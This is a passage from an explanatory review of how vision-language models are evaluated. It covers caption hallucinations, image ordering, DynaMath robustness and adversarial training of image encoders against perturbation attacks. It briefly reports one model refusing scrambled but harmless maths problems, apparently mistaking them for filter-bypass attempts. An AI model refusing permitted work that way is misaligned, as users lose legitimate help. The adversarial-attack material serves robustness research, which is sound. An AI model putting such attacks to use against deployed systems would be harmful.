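score(a, b) = |C(a) ∩ C(b)| / (|C(a)| + |C(b)|),

where C(a) is the set of captions that mention behaviour a. The score is 0 if the two never appear together and 0.5 if they always do. They added up the scores for each caption. The totals were mostly between 0.05 and 0.15 for captions without hallucinated behaviours and above 0.4 for captions with them.

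This fits the idea that models fill gaps with familiar combinations. But the captions apparently came from LLaVA-OneVision, the model under test. If the model often hallucinates the same action in similar scenes, that action will get a high score whether or not the combination was common in its training data.

To test the snowball effect, researchers divided each sequence into ten parts and blurred or partly covered one part at a time. Damage to the first tenth increased behavioural hallucinations most, and damage at the end made almost no difference. The experiment changes the suspected cause instead of only measuring a correlation, but the result has another possible explanation. The opening images often introduce the people, objects and setting, so damaging them may simply remove more information. Researchers could separate the two explanations by leaving the images intact, giving the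 model a false first sentence and letting it continue the description.

Hallucinations also became more common when the researchers sampled more frames per second from the same videos. The extra frames added no events, so this result fits the earlier finding about token length at least as well as it fits a snowball effect.

### Removing an unsupported action

You and your colleagues also designed SHE, a correction method that needs no further training. It first compares the model's vector for each behaviour in a caption, such as "washes the bowl", with the vectors of all the image patches. The highest similarity in any frame becomes the behaviour's confidence score, and SHE flags behaviours with low scores as likely hallucinations.

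SHE doesn't choose some frames and discard the rest. For each patch that needs correcting, it gathers the matching patches from neighbouring frames, and it uses a wider window when the behaviour's vector is more uncertain. It then changes each patch vector E by subtracting part of its overlap with the behaviour's vector e:

E′ = E − α [(E · e) / ‖e‖²] e.

The model continues from the corrected vectors. With α = 1, the formula removes the overlap completely. You et al. set α to between 4 and 5 times (1 − confidence), so a behaviour with a confidence of 0.25 gets an α of at least 3. This reverses the overlap and at least doubles its size, which pushes the image vectors away from the suspected action.

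The detection step is especially weak on events because it looks for the single best-matching patch, and a half-open drawer could match "opens the drawer" and "closes the drawer" equally well.

To measure the results, the researchers introduced two BEACH scores, for which lower is better:

- BEACH_S is the share of captions that contain at least one hallucinated behaviour.
- BEACH_I is the number of hallucinated behaviours divided by the number of annotated behaviours.

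SHE was tested with Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and LLaVA-NeXT-Video on four collections of image sequences, including Mementos. It had a lower BEACH_S than three existing correction methods in all twelve comparisons, averaging 3.0 points below the best of them. With SHE, between 35.9% and 46.9% of captions on Mementos still contained a hallucinated behaviour. The tables don't include the unmodified models, so they don't show how much SHE improves on them.

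More seriously, an appendix table gives a second set of results for the same models, methods and datasets, and all 48 of its BEACH_S values are 1.08 times those in the main table, to two decimal places. Separate measurements would almost never produce that pattern, and the paper doesn't explain it. Until someone repeats the work, the reported gains are poor evidence that SHE works, and the blurring experiment deserves similar caution.

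### Putting images in order

Ordering tasks are easier to score than free descriptions. One of the twelve tasks in *MuirBench* (2024) asks models to arrange images to match a text. GPT-4o scored 23.4%, close to the 22.8% expected by chance, while people scored 87.5%. These scores are consistent with a set of 64 questions, of which GPT-4o would have answered 15 correctly.

When Das and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision on other multi-image tasks, its overall MuirBench score rose from 41.7% to 51.3%, but its ordering score fell from 17.2% to 12.5%. The drop in ordering is only about three questions, so the training may have had no effect on ordering.

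*Burn After Reading* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of models from 2024 and early 2025. It covers 38 models and 2,085 image sequences from cartoons, films and photo albums. In one task, the model sees the images in the right order and chooses the matching order for a set of sentences. In the other, it sees the sentences in the right order and chooses the order of the images. Both tasks offer five possible orders.

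| | Order the sentences | Order the images |
|---|---|---|
| People (40 sequences per task) | 89.3% | 77.9% |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 86.3% | 53.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 75.1% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 55.1% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 23.0% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 20% |

Song, Du and colleagues tested GPT-4o's ability to match captions to images separately from its ability to put the images in order. On the sequences where it matched every caption correctly, it ordered the images correctly only 23.5% of the time. The captions already gave the order, so failure to recognise the events can't explain that score.

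Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score to 81.4% for sentences but only 33.8% for images. The main tests joined the images into one picture, but this doesn't seem to explain the low image score, since separate images gave similar results in a preliminary trial.

### Do newer models use the order?

There seem to be no published Mementos or MuirBench ordering scores for the leading models of 2026. Newer tests mostly use video, which a model usually receives as a series of frames. To find out whether a score depends on order, researchers can shuffle the frames and ask the same questions. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) defines the difference as

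order-gain = accuracy(full video) − accuracy(shuffled frames).

Shuffling lowers accuracy only slightly on most benchmarks. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this control on 51 video benchmarks with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B. The median benchmark kept 96% of its accuracy, so a score of 60% would fall to about 58%. Some of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing, which shuffling doesn't affect.

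This doesn't prove that the models ignore order, because many of the questions may be answerable without it. A model can answer "What is the man cooking?" from frames in any order. It may also guess a likely sequence of events from common knowledge. *What Happens When* (2025) gives this explanation for a similar result on nine benchmarks.

Some newer benchmarks shuffle frames to identify questions that depend on their order. *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) labels a question "temporal" only if GPT-4o answers it correctly when the frames are in order but not when they are shuffled. GPT-5's accuracy on *TimeBlind* (2026) was about chance when the frames were shuffled.

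Current models can work out some of the order of images on their own. *HAVEN* (2026) tests whether they can put shuffled video shots back in sequence. All the multimodal models given the images scored higher than GPT-5.4 given only written descriptions of the shots, so the images contained useful clues. GPT-5.2's score more than doubled when it also received a full written account of the video, so it had missed much of the order when it had only the images.

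The newest scores for leading models come from Video-Index, a set of 840 hard questions that Song, Xu and colleagues selected from existing benchmarks. On the 210 questions about time, among models that could use tools to find and enlarge frames, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.7%, Claude Opus 5 77.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.1%. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 scored 56.2%, and the nine open models scored between 10.0% and 21.0%.

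The way the questions were selected makes some of these comparisons unfair. The researchers removed questions that small Qwen3-VL models could answer, which probably lowered the scores of similar open models. They also used Claude Opus 5 to verify the answers, which may have removed questions where it disagreed with the official answer. People scored 68.0% on the questions about time, but the published percentages suggest that they answered only about 25 of them, too few to show that the best models now outperform people.

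The main results include a control without the video, but no shuffled-frame control for these leading models. The screening removed questions that the smallest Qwen3-VL model could answer from shuffled frames, but a much stronger model might still be able to answer some of the remaining questions that way.

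## Why does a redrawn maths problem get a different answer?

The graph of f(x) = |x| is a V with its corner at zero, so the function has no derivative at x = 0. If the V is shifted sideways, the corner moves and the function does have a derivative at x = 0. When asked whether the function was differentiable at that point, GPT-4o answered correctly for the V with its corner at zero. But when *DYNAMATH* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested it on eight versions with the V shifted sideways, it got seven wrong, still placing the corner at zero.

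Solving a visual maths problem involves reading the diagram (where is the corner?), choosing a method (a function has no derivative at a corner) and calculating, though this problem needs hardly any calculation. Moving the V changes only what the model has to read. The new picture shows the change, so the model doesn't have to imagine it, as it would with a counterfactual instruction.

GPT-4o may not have read much of the original graph either, even though it answered correctly. "No derivative at zero" is the textbook answer for |x|, and a model that always gave it would be wrong about every shifted graph but would still pass a benchmark that included only the original.

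### Ten versions of 501 problems

Zou and colleagues built DynaMath to catch failures like this. It has 501 problems, mostly at high-school and undergraduate level, each written as a Python program that picks new values at random, draws the diagram and works out the correct answer. Depending on the problem, the program changes the numbers, the angles of a shape, the type of function, the links in a network or only the colours. In 31 problems, only the text changes. They generated ten variants of each problem and tested 14 models on all 5,010 questions.

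Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if a model answers variant j of problem i correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

average accuracy = (1/5010) Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ,

worst-case accuracy = (1/501) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ.

Average accuracy is the share of all questions the model gets right. Worst-case accuracy is the share of problems it gets right in all ten variants, so one wrong answer makes the whole problem count as wrong. Zou and colleagues define reasoning robustness as worst-case accuracy divided by average accuracy. It is 100% if the model gets either all or none of the variants right for each problem.

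| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 35.3% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 34.7% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 26.9% | 44% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 55.1% | 28.3% | 51% |
| InternVL2 76B | 54.0% | 24.6% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 44.0% | 13.0% | 30% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 42.1% | 13.8% | 33% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 27.1% | 6.0% | 22% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 16.6% | 1.8% | 11% |

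Twenty science and engineering students averaged 77.3%, but together they answered only two variants of each problem, so there is no human worst-case score. Zou and colleagues write that people can reliably apply the same steps to slightly modified problems, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

They also report that average accuracy falls as the problems get harder, but those figures contain an error. For undergraduate problems, they list Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst-case accuracy as 33.5% and its average accuracy as 33.3%. This is impossible, because worst-case accuracy counts only the problems a model solves in every variant, so it can't be higher than the average. The overall scores agree with the separate scores for each topic, so the error probably doesn't affect the table above.

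### The same average can hide very different models

Two models can have the same average accuracy of 90% but very different worst-case accuracy, which is the share of problems a model solves in all ten variants. If one model has a 90% chance of solving any variant of any problem, with each attempt independent of the others, it solves all ten variants of a problem with probability 0.9¹⁰, so its worst-case accuracy is about 35%. If the other model always solves nine problems out of ten and always fails the tenth, its worst-case accuracy is 90%.

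GPT-4o solved all ten variants of 34.7% of the problems. If it had an independent 63.7% chance of solving each variant, it would solve all ten for only about 1% of the problems (0.637¹⁰). If it were perfectly consistent, it would solve all ten for 63.7% of them. Its actual result is about halfway between the two.

Worst-case accuracy also depends on the number of variants. The first imaginary model would score 59% with five variants and 12% with twenty. Worst-case scores from different benchmarks are therefore comparable only if the benchmarks use the same number of variants. *Sci-Rho* (2026), which has 606 science and maths problems in seven languages, adopted both of DynaMath's measures and also uses ten variants.

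Lucky guesses can lower the ratio of worst-case to average accuracy, especially for weak models. About a third of DynaMath's questions are multiple-choice. If each had four options, guessing on them would add nearly nine points to a model's average accuracy and almost nothing to its worst-case accuracy. LLaVA-1.5 averaged only 16.6%, so its ratio of 11% may reflect lucky guesses more than fragile reasoning.

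The ten variants are also not always equally hard. A textbook author picks numbers that work out neatly, while a random generator may produce awkward ones. Zou and colleagues think this explains many of the calculation errors. Some of the gap between average and worst-case accuracy may therefore come from harder arithmetic, even when the model reads every diagram correctly.

### What repeated runs can and can't show

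In the first imaginary model, random slips alone reduced 90% to 35%, so a low worst-case score doesn't prove that a model has trouble with particular variants. To find out, researchers need to ask it exactly the same question several times. If it sometimes answers correctly, the first error may have been a slip, but if it fails every time, the error has something to do with that variant.

Zou and colleagues asked four models 501 questions five times each and measured how often the answers matched the first one. Agreement was 94.1% for GPT-4o, 92.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 98.9% for Qwen2-VL 72B and 99.0% for InternVL2 76B. They concluded that randomness doesn't explain the low worst-case scores.

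This is convincing for the two open models but less so for GPT-4o and Gemini, because small error rates add up over ten variants. If GPT-4o could solve a problem but went wrong 5.9% of the time, it would get all ten variants right only 54% of the time (0.941¹⁰). For Qwen2-VL the same calculation gives 90%. The calculation overstates the effect of randomness, since some answers will have changed from one wrong answer to another, but it shows that even with 94% agreement, randomness can matter over ten variants.

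The better evidence is that models solved some variants of a problem but failed others every time they were asked, a pattern that random slips can't easily explain. This happened on 21.8% of the problems for GPT-4o, 18.4% for Gemini, 29.9% for Qwen2-VL and 28.3% for InternVL2.

Even so, it isn't clear how strongly the models favoured their wrong answers. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to zero. At that setting a model always picks the most probable next word, so it should give nearly the same answer each time, even when another answer is almost as probable. In such a close case, a small change to the drawing could switch the model from the right answer to the wrong one, which it would then repeat. Repeating the questions at a higher temperature would separate these cases from firm misreadings.

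A model can also be consistent but usually wrong. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether models could tell which way the symbols on an eye chart were pointing. In Gemini's fast mode, its answers matched each other 96% of the time but were right only 43% of the time.

### Which step goes wrong?

Zou and colleagues went through 169 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and attributed 33.1% to misreading the figure, 26.6% to faulty reasoning, 18.9% to calculation errors, 17.8% to invented information and the remaining few to missing knowledge. If some of the invented information was about the diagram, misreading could account for up to half of the errors.

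In about 4% of its failures, Claude gave the same answer whatever the picture showed. When asked for the period of a sine wave, it usually answered 2π, even when the researchers had redrawn the wave with a period of π or 4π. They call this memorisation. It is similar to the failure on pictures of animals with an extra leg, where the usual answer was also given despite what the picture showed.

The breakdown covers all of Claude's errors, including those on problems it might fail in every variant, so it doesn't directly explain why a model solves one variant and fails another. Explaining that would require comparing the model's working on the two.

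### Could the model answer from the text alone?

A diagram and its question often repeat the same information. MathVerse, a benchmark from 2024, varies how much of a problem's information is in the diagram and how much is in the text, according to *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026). For instance, a geometry problem could give the length of a side in words or only label it in the drawing. A model that solves the first version and fails the second can do the maths but can't get the length from the picture. If a model does just as well with no diagram at all, its score on that problem isn't evidence that it can read diagrams.

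Damaging the image is a weaker version of the same test. In *BRUCE* (August 2026), Rehman and Shafique ran this version on multiple-choice questions from MathVista, a widely used collection of maths questions about images. They blurred each image, lowered its contrast, rotated it by up to 20 degrees or cropped it to its centre. In a separate test, they cut away more and more of the image from one side.

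| Model | Original image | Damaged image | Image cut from one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 71.9% | 69.4% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 69.6% | 68.6% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.2% | 58.2% | 59.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 32.4% | 32.4% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32.0% | 34.5% | 11.4% |

The first kind of damage made very little difference. Rehman and Shafique suggest that many MathVista questions remain "partially solvable" when the image loses some detail. For example, a blurred bar chart may still show which bar is tallest. But the models may also have answered some questions from the text and the options. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it has no condition without an image.

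Cutting the image from one side halved InternVL2.5's score, so that model must have been using the pictures. GPT-4.1 lost only half a point on average, which is harder to explain unless many of the questions don't need the missing parts. LLaVA-NeXT did better with parts of the image missing. Its score was also identical for original and damaged images, both here and on a set of chemistry questions, which is consistent with the model giving the same answers whatever the image showed.

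Some of the scores suggest problems with the test more than with the models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model, scored less than half as high as the much older InternVL2.5-8B, and it would be surprising if its true accuracy were that much lower. On another set of chemistry questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% with the original images and 13.6% with parts of the images removed. Rehman and Shafique reject an implementation error as the explanation, partly because they got the same result when they reran the test. But they used the same prompt and the same program to read the answers, so any fault in either would have recurred.

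### Does the error come from reading or reasoning?

VRIQ, the benchmark by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, has 1,391 puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. Like the maths problems, they require a model to read a picture and then work something out from it. Some involve finding the missing picture in a grid, and others involve recognising a rotated figure or picking the odd one out. The abstract set uses geometric shapes, and the "natural" set uses pictures of real objects.

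On the abstract puzzles, without tools, three leading models of 2026 averaged 53.1% and 17 other models averaged 26.8%. The three leading models' scores varied widely, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5 at 47.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 70.9%. On the natural puzzles, the leading models averaged 73.9% and the others 41.3%. People scored 90.3% on the abstract puzzles and 97.7% on the natural ones, so the newest models have improved a great deal but are still well behind people.

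To separate reading from reasoning, the researchers asked five models to describe each of 209 natural puzzles before solving it. GPT-5.2 then compared each description with one that people had checked. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages and doesn't appear in the paper.

| Model | All puzzles solved | Correct descriptions | Solved after a correct description | Solved after a faulty description |
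|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 26.8% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7% | 62.2% | 69.2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.3% | 90.7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 85.6% | 91.1% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.0% | 84.7% | 88.1% | 88% |

The three older models usually got the answer wrong when they had described the picture wrongly, which is what one would expect if they had misread it. A faulty description made no difference for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude solved about 27 of the 30 puzzles it had described wrongly. The newer models may use details that they leave out of their descriptions, or they may work out the answer before they write anything, a possibility that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues raise. Either way, these two models' descriptions don't reliably show what they read in the picture.

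The three best models still got 9% to 12% of the puzzles wrong after giving descriptions that GPT-5.2 judged correct. This fits the earlier finding that models can read every card in a grid and still choose the wrong combination. But people disagreed with GPT-5.2 on about 7% of the descriptions, so some of those it judged correct probably contained mistakes.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also gave three of the models the checked descriptions along with the pictures. This moves information from the picture into the text, the opposite of hiding a length in the diagram. On puzzles that ask for the next item in a sequence, LLaVA-1.6 gained 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-VL gained 28.4. GPT-4o gained at most 6 points on any type of puzzle and still got 10% to 17% wrong. So the weaker models had mainly lacked accurate information about the picture, or found the same information easier to use as text.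 The researchers didn't run this test on the 2026 models.

### Scrambled text without a diagram

Text-only problems remove the diagram from the comparison. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (April 2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, and altered the text in 13 ways without changing the numbers or the answers. For example, they wrote words backwards, mixed the letters of two problems together, or laid out the text along a winding path through a grid. They told the model how to undo every alteration except the one that only added double negatives.

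Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them.

This benchmark changes only how a problem is presented, so a drop in score can't come from harder arithmetic, as it might in DynaMath, which changes the problem itself and presents it normally. The drop can still come from having to unscramble the text. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the snake ran horizontally and 65% when it ran vertically, although the maths was identical. At least two leading models can cope with quite bizarre text, but these results don't show whether they would cope with a redrawn graph.

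### How do newer models do on DynaMath?

Average scores have risen a lot. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists Qwen3.6 Plus at 88.0% and an average of 86.4% for five recent models. All five results come from the models' own developers. Very small models have improved too. *You Only Think Once* (2026) reports 45.3% for the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, slightly above the 44.0% reported for the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 in 2024. Having the small model write out its reasoning before answering raised its score only to 46.8% and used about four times as much text.

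DynaMath's programs are public, so a developer could use them to generate as many practice questions as they liked. None of these sources reports that anyone did, but the possibility is a reason to be careful with the higher scores.

Worst-case scores are harder to find. A list from March 2026, Wizwand's *Visual Mathematical Reasoning on DynaMath worst*, covers mostly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best of them, OpenMMReasoner, scored 34.9%, about the same as GPT-4o. That is progress for a small model, since Qwen2-VL 7B had scored 13.8%. But the leading models of 2026 aren't on the list, and their worst-case scores can't be inferred from their averages. A model with an average of 88% would have a worst-case accuracy of 88% if it were perfectly consistent and about 28% if its errors fell at random.

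### Do cropping, code and drawing tools help?

No published test seems to compare worst-case accuracy on DynaMath with and without tools. Enlarging part of a graph could make a value easier to read, and running code could remove most calculation errors. But if the model misreads the position of the corner of the V, code that uses that position will still give the wrong answer.

The closest evidence comes from VRIQ (Khezresmaeilzadeh et al.), which tested OpenAI's o3 with and without a tool that let it crop, enlarge and rotate images and run Python code.

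| Puzzles | Without tools | With tools | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, all types | 55.8% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Natural, rotated figures | 40.2% | 91.8% | 98.3% |
| Natural, 3D shapes | 48.6% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Abstract, all types | 33.8% | 50.4% | 90.3% |
| Abstract, rotated figures | 41.9% | 68.2% | 93.3% |
| Abstract, 3D shapes | 23.8% | 35.2% | 85.0% |

These are large gains, especially on puzzles where the model can rotate the picture instead of imagining the rotation. Using the tools also gave o3 more computation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tools or the extra computation helped. When the researchers raised only GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort, from medium to high, its score rose by just 3.6 points on the abstract puzzles and 0.9 points on the natural ones. That suggests the tools matter, though the two models may respond differently to extra computation.

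Drawing can help even when a problem comes without a picture. *Figure It Out* (Chen, Meng and Zhou, 2025) trained Qwen3-VL-32B to write code that draws diagrams while it works on text-only maths problems. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 66.2% to 79.3%. A version that could run code but never saw its drawings reached 76.7%, so most of the gain didn't depend on seeing them. On BeyondAIME, a harder set of 100 problems, the original model scored 43%, the version without the drawings 47% and the version with them 54%. The drawings seem to have helped more there, but the difference is only seven problems, each attempted once. Ready-made pictures from an image generator didn't help on either set. None of these problems came with a diagram that the model could misread.

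## Does training on adversarial examples protect the model?

Adversarial training reduces the damage from small perturbations but usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. A program searches for a perturbation that makes the current model answer a training question wrongly, as an attacker with the model's weights would. It then adjusts the weights so that the model answers correctly despite the perturbation. This changes the model's weaknesses, so the program has to search again for the next batch of images.

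In the notation used earlier for attacks, the aim is to find the weights θ that achieve

min_θ average over (x, q, y) of [ max_δ L(F_θ(x + δ, q), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

Adversarial training alternates between an attack, which looks for the perturbation that maximizes the model's loss, and a training step, which adjusts the weights to minimize that loss. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the program takes a few gradient steps and uses the worst perturbation it finds, though an attacker who searches longer may find a worse one.

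Each gradient step in the search for an adversarial example adds a forward and backward pass through the model, so training with a three-step search takes about four times as much compute. Clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) also tends to fall, because the model learns to ignore fragile patterns that attackers exploit but that help it on ordinary photographs.

### Repairing CLIP or training a new encoder

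The approach that needs the least compute is to retrain only the vision encoder. TeCoA, an early method by Mao and colleagues, trained CLIP to classify perturbed ImageNet photographs correctly. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that this training uses only ImageNet's category names, so it can distort the vectors of images that show anything else. They add that it constrains only the direction of each vector, although multimodal models also use its length.

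Their own method, FARE, needs no category names. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_orig, and trains a new encoder φ to minimise

max_z ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖², with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

The new encoder is trained to give a perturbed image nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean image. The permitted perturbations include no change at all, so clean images also keep nearly the same vectors. Developers can therefore put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. Training took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

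A FARE encoder trained at 4/255 raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQA-v2 under a 4/255 attack from 0% to 30.5%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 74.5% to 68.3%. Training at 2/255 gave 23.0% under attack and 71.7% on clean images. Sim-CLIP, a later method by Hossain and Imteaj, also fine-tunes CLIP while keeping its vectors close to the original ones.

A more compute-intensive approach is to repeat CLIP's original training with perturbed images. The training program alters each image to make the encoder match it with the wrong caption, then trains the encoder to match the altered image with the right one. The new encoder doesn't have to resemble CLIP, but the connector and language model then have to learn to use it.

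In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder this way on more than five billion samples of web images with captions. They did most of the training on images 112 pixels wide, which have 64 patches instead of 576, but it still took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

Adversarial training can also cover the whole multimodal model. During visual instruction tuning, the training program perturbs each image to make the correct answer less likely, and the model learns to give that answer anyway. Wang and colleagues did this with 32 graphics processors in about a day and a half, far less than they needed for the encoder.

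### How much do these methods help?

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared all these approaches in LLaVA-1.5 7B. The comparison used 500 images from each of four question-answering datasets and two captioning datasets.

The strongest attack had full access to the model and a budget of 8/255. It attacked each image using several correct answers in turn, then used more precise arithmetic to attack any images on which those attacks had failed. The table gives average accuracy across the four question sets, and separately for TextVQA, the set that requires reading text in the image. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under the strongest attack.

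| Encoder and training | All four question sets | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.5% → 0% | 42.9% → 0% |
| Ordinary CLIP, adversarial instruction tuning | 36.5% → 0% | 24.5% → 0% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 36.6% → 10.1% | 9.8% → 1.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 46.4% → 13.1% | 24.9% → 4.7% |
| FARE | 48.5% → 14.2% | 31.0% → 5.7% |
| AdvXL-G, adversarially pretrained on image-text pairs, then trained on ImageNet | 45.8% → 22.4% | 22.6% → 9.4% |
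| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarially pretrained on image-text pairs | 51.9% → 25.9% | 39.0% → 16.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial instruction tuning | 49.4% → 30.2% | 36.3% → 18.4% |

The best model kept about 61% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 29% for FARE and none for ordinary CLIP. Captioning followed the same pattern, with average CIDEr scores under attack of 1.1 for ordinary CLIP, 13.0 for FARE, 41.6 for AdvXLCLIP-L and 43.5 after adversarial instruction tuning. AdvXLCLIP-L has the same size and design as the CLIP encoder it replaced, so extra capacity can't explain its advantage.

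These figures are upper limits on how well the models would withstand a determined attacker. Under a simpler attack with the same 8/255 budget, ordinary CLIP appeared to keep 12.5% accuracy and FARE 25.9%. The stronger attack reduced those to 0% and 14.2%. The best model fell less, from 34.0% to 30.2%.

Other groups have made some of the same measurements. Wang and colleagues tested FARE themselves and trained LLaVA with their own encoder. Both groups used an attack procedure designed by Schlarmann and colleagues. The table compares accuracy on VQA-v2 at 8/255, again with clean accuracy first.

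| Defence | Wang and colleagues | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary CLIP) | 71.5% → 0% | 75.5% → 0% |
| FARE | 66.4% → 20.7% | 67.1% → 19.1% |
| Adversarially pretrained encoder | 74.8% → 41.1% | 72.4% → 37.6% |
| The same, with adversarial instruction tuning at 4/255 | 73.8% → 43.9% | 67.6% → 42.8% |
| The same, with adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 | 69.5% → 52.4% | not tested |

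The two groups' results agree closely, especially on FARE, which neither group had a reason to favour. The agreement is weaker evidence for adversarial pretraining, because two of the researchers who wrote *Double Visual Defense* also helped to create the AdvXL encoders that Malik and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues' defence also looks slightly too good compared with the first row of their results, because the version of CLIP in that row takes smaller images. In a separate comparison with the 336-pixel CLIP, their undefended model scored 76.6% on clean VQA-v2 images and the model with their encoder scored 75.9%.

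These results all come from LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. Malik and colleagues also tested OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model, and found the same ranking of ordinary CLIP, FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L. None of the three studies trained a leading commercial model this way.

### Why does the starting encoder matter?

Adversarial instruction tuning helped only when the encoder was already robust, and otherwise did harm. With ordinary CLIP, it cut clean accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% and left accuracy under attack near zero. Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can disrupt the connection between vision and language if the visual features are fragile.

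A more specific reason may be that the encoder stayed frozen in this experiment, and training updated only the connector and language model. An attack on CLIP can make a photograph of three cars produce the vectors of a different scene. The language model is then trained to answer "three" from visual tokens that contain little or no evidence of the cars. It can lower its training loss only by relying less on the image and more on the question, which would also make it worse on clean photographs.

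Wang and colleagues report the same failure when adversarial instruction tuning of a LLaVA built on ordinary CLIP produced "a completely crashed model". In their successful runs, they also trained the encoder, at a twentieth of the normal learning rate. If they also did this in the failed run, unfreezing the encoder isn't enough to prevent the failure.

It is less clear what makes a good starting encoder. Malik and colleagues say that adversarial pretraining on images paired with text is critical, and that scale alone is insufficient. But their only encoder without such pretraining, ViT-B/16, is also smaller and was trained on far less data. To separate these factors, they would need to test a large encoder trained adversarially on a huge collection of images without captions.

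The paper also proposes a way to choose an encoder in advance that takes little compute. The method fits a linear map from the encoder's vectors to CLIP's, then tests whether the mapped vectors can still classify images under a very small attack. The AdvXL encoders did well on this test and ViT-B/16 did poorly, which matches their later results in LLaVA. This match is promising but not conclusive, because only three encoders from the test were also tried in the full model.

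FARE's weaker results don't seem to come from a poor fit with the language model. When Malik and colleagues fully fine-tuned LLaVA with the FARE encoder, its COCO caption score rose from 108.7 to 117.3 on clean images, but only from 17.9 to 18.0 under the strongest attack.

### Which parts of the training are worth the cost?

Adding perturbations during the connector's initial training, as well as during instruction tuning, made almost no difference. The average caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 42.0, and question-answering accuracy rose from 30.2% to 30.7%.

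The number of steps in the search mattered a little more. Accuracy under attack was 27.3% after training with one-step attacks, 30.2% with three steps and 29.8% with five. A developer with limited compute could therefore get most of the benefit from one step.

Training the encoder during adversarial instruction tuning lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Malik and colleagues infer that the encoder should be kept frozen during training. Wang and colleagues trained the encoder at a lower learning rate, and their models still became more robust. The lower rate may have prevented the damage, or a frozen encoder may have done even better, but they didn't publish a version with a frozen encoder for comparison.

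Using two encoders doesn't help if one is fragile, because the fragile one gives the attacker another way to change the answer. With AdvXL-G alone, average accuracy on three question sets under a simpler 8/255 attack was 32.1%. When Malik and colleagues added ordinary CLIP, accuracy fell to 15.9%, slightly below the 17.1% for CLIP alone.

### When is the loss of clean accuracy worth it?

Suppose a share p of the images that a model receives are attacked as strongly as in Malik and colleagues' test. Its overall accuracy is then

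(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × attacked accuracy.

By this measure, replacing ordinary CLIP with AdvXLCLIP-L gives a net benefit once about 9% of images are attacked. Adding adversarial instruction tuning to AdvXLCLIP-L lowers scores by 2.4 points on clean images and raises them by 4.3 on attacked ones, so it gives a net benefit only when more than about 36% of images are attacked. Few ordinary users are likely to encounter that many attacked images.

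The calculation gives all mistakes equal weight, which is wrong for content moderation. Someone trying to post a forbidden image will attack that particular image, and the moderator may care much more about missing it than about a few extra errors on other images.

The loss also depends on the task. FARE lowered scores by 6 points on average across the four question sets but by nearly 12 on TextVQA. Much of the damage to reading seems to come from training on ImageNet, where a model has to name objects and rarely needs to read. AdvXLCLIP-H, a larger encoder with adversarial pretraining, scored 42.3% on clean TextVQA images, almost the same as ordinary CLIP, while AdvXL-H, which had further adversarial training on ImageNet, scored 21.0%. An encoder that learns to ignore small changes might also ignore the thin strokes of letters, but AdvXLCLIP-H's score suggests that adversarial training doesn't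 always have this effect.

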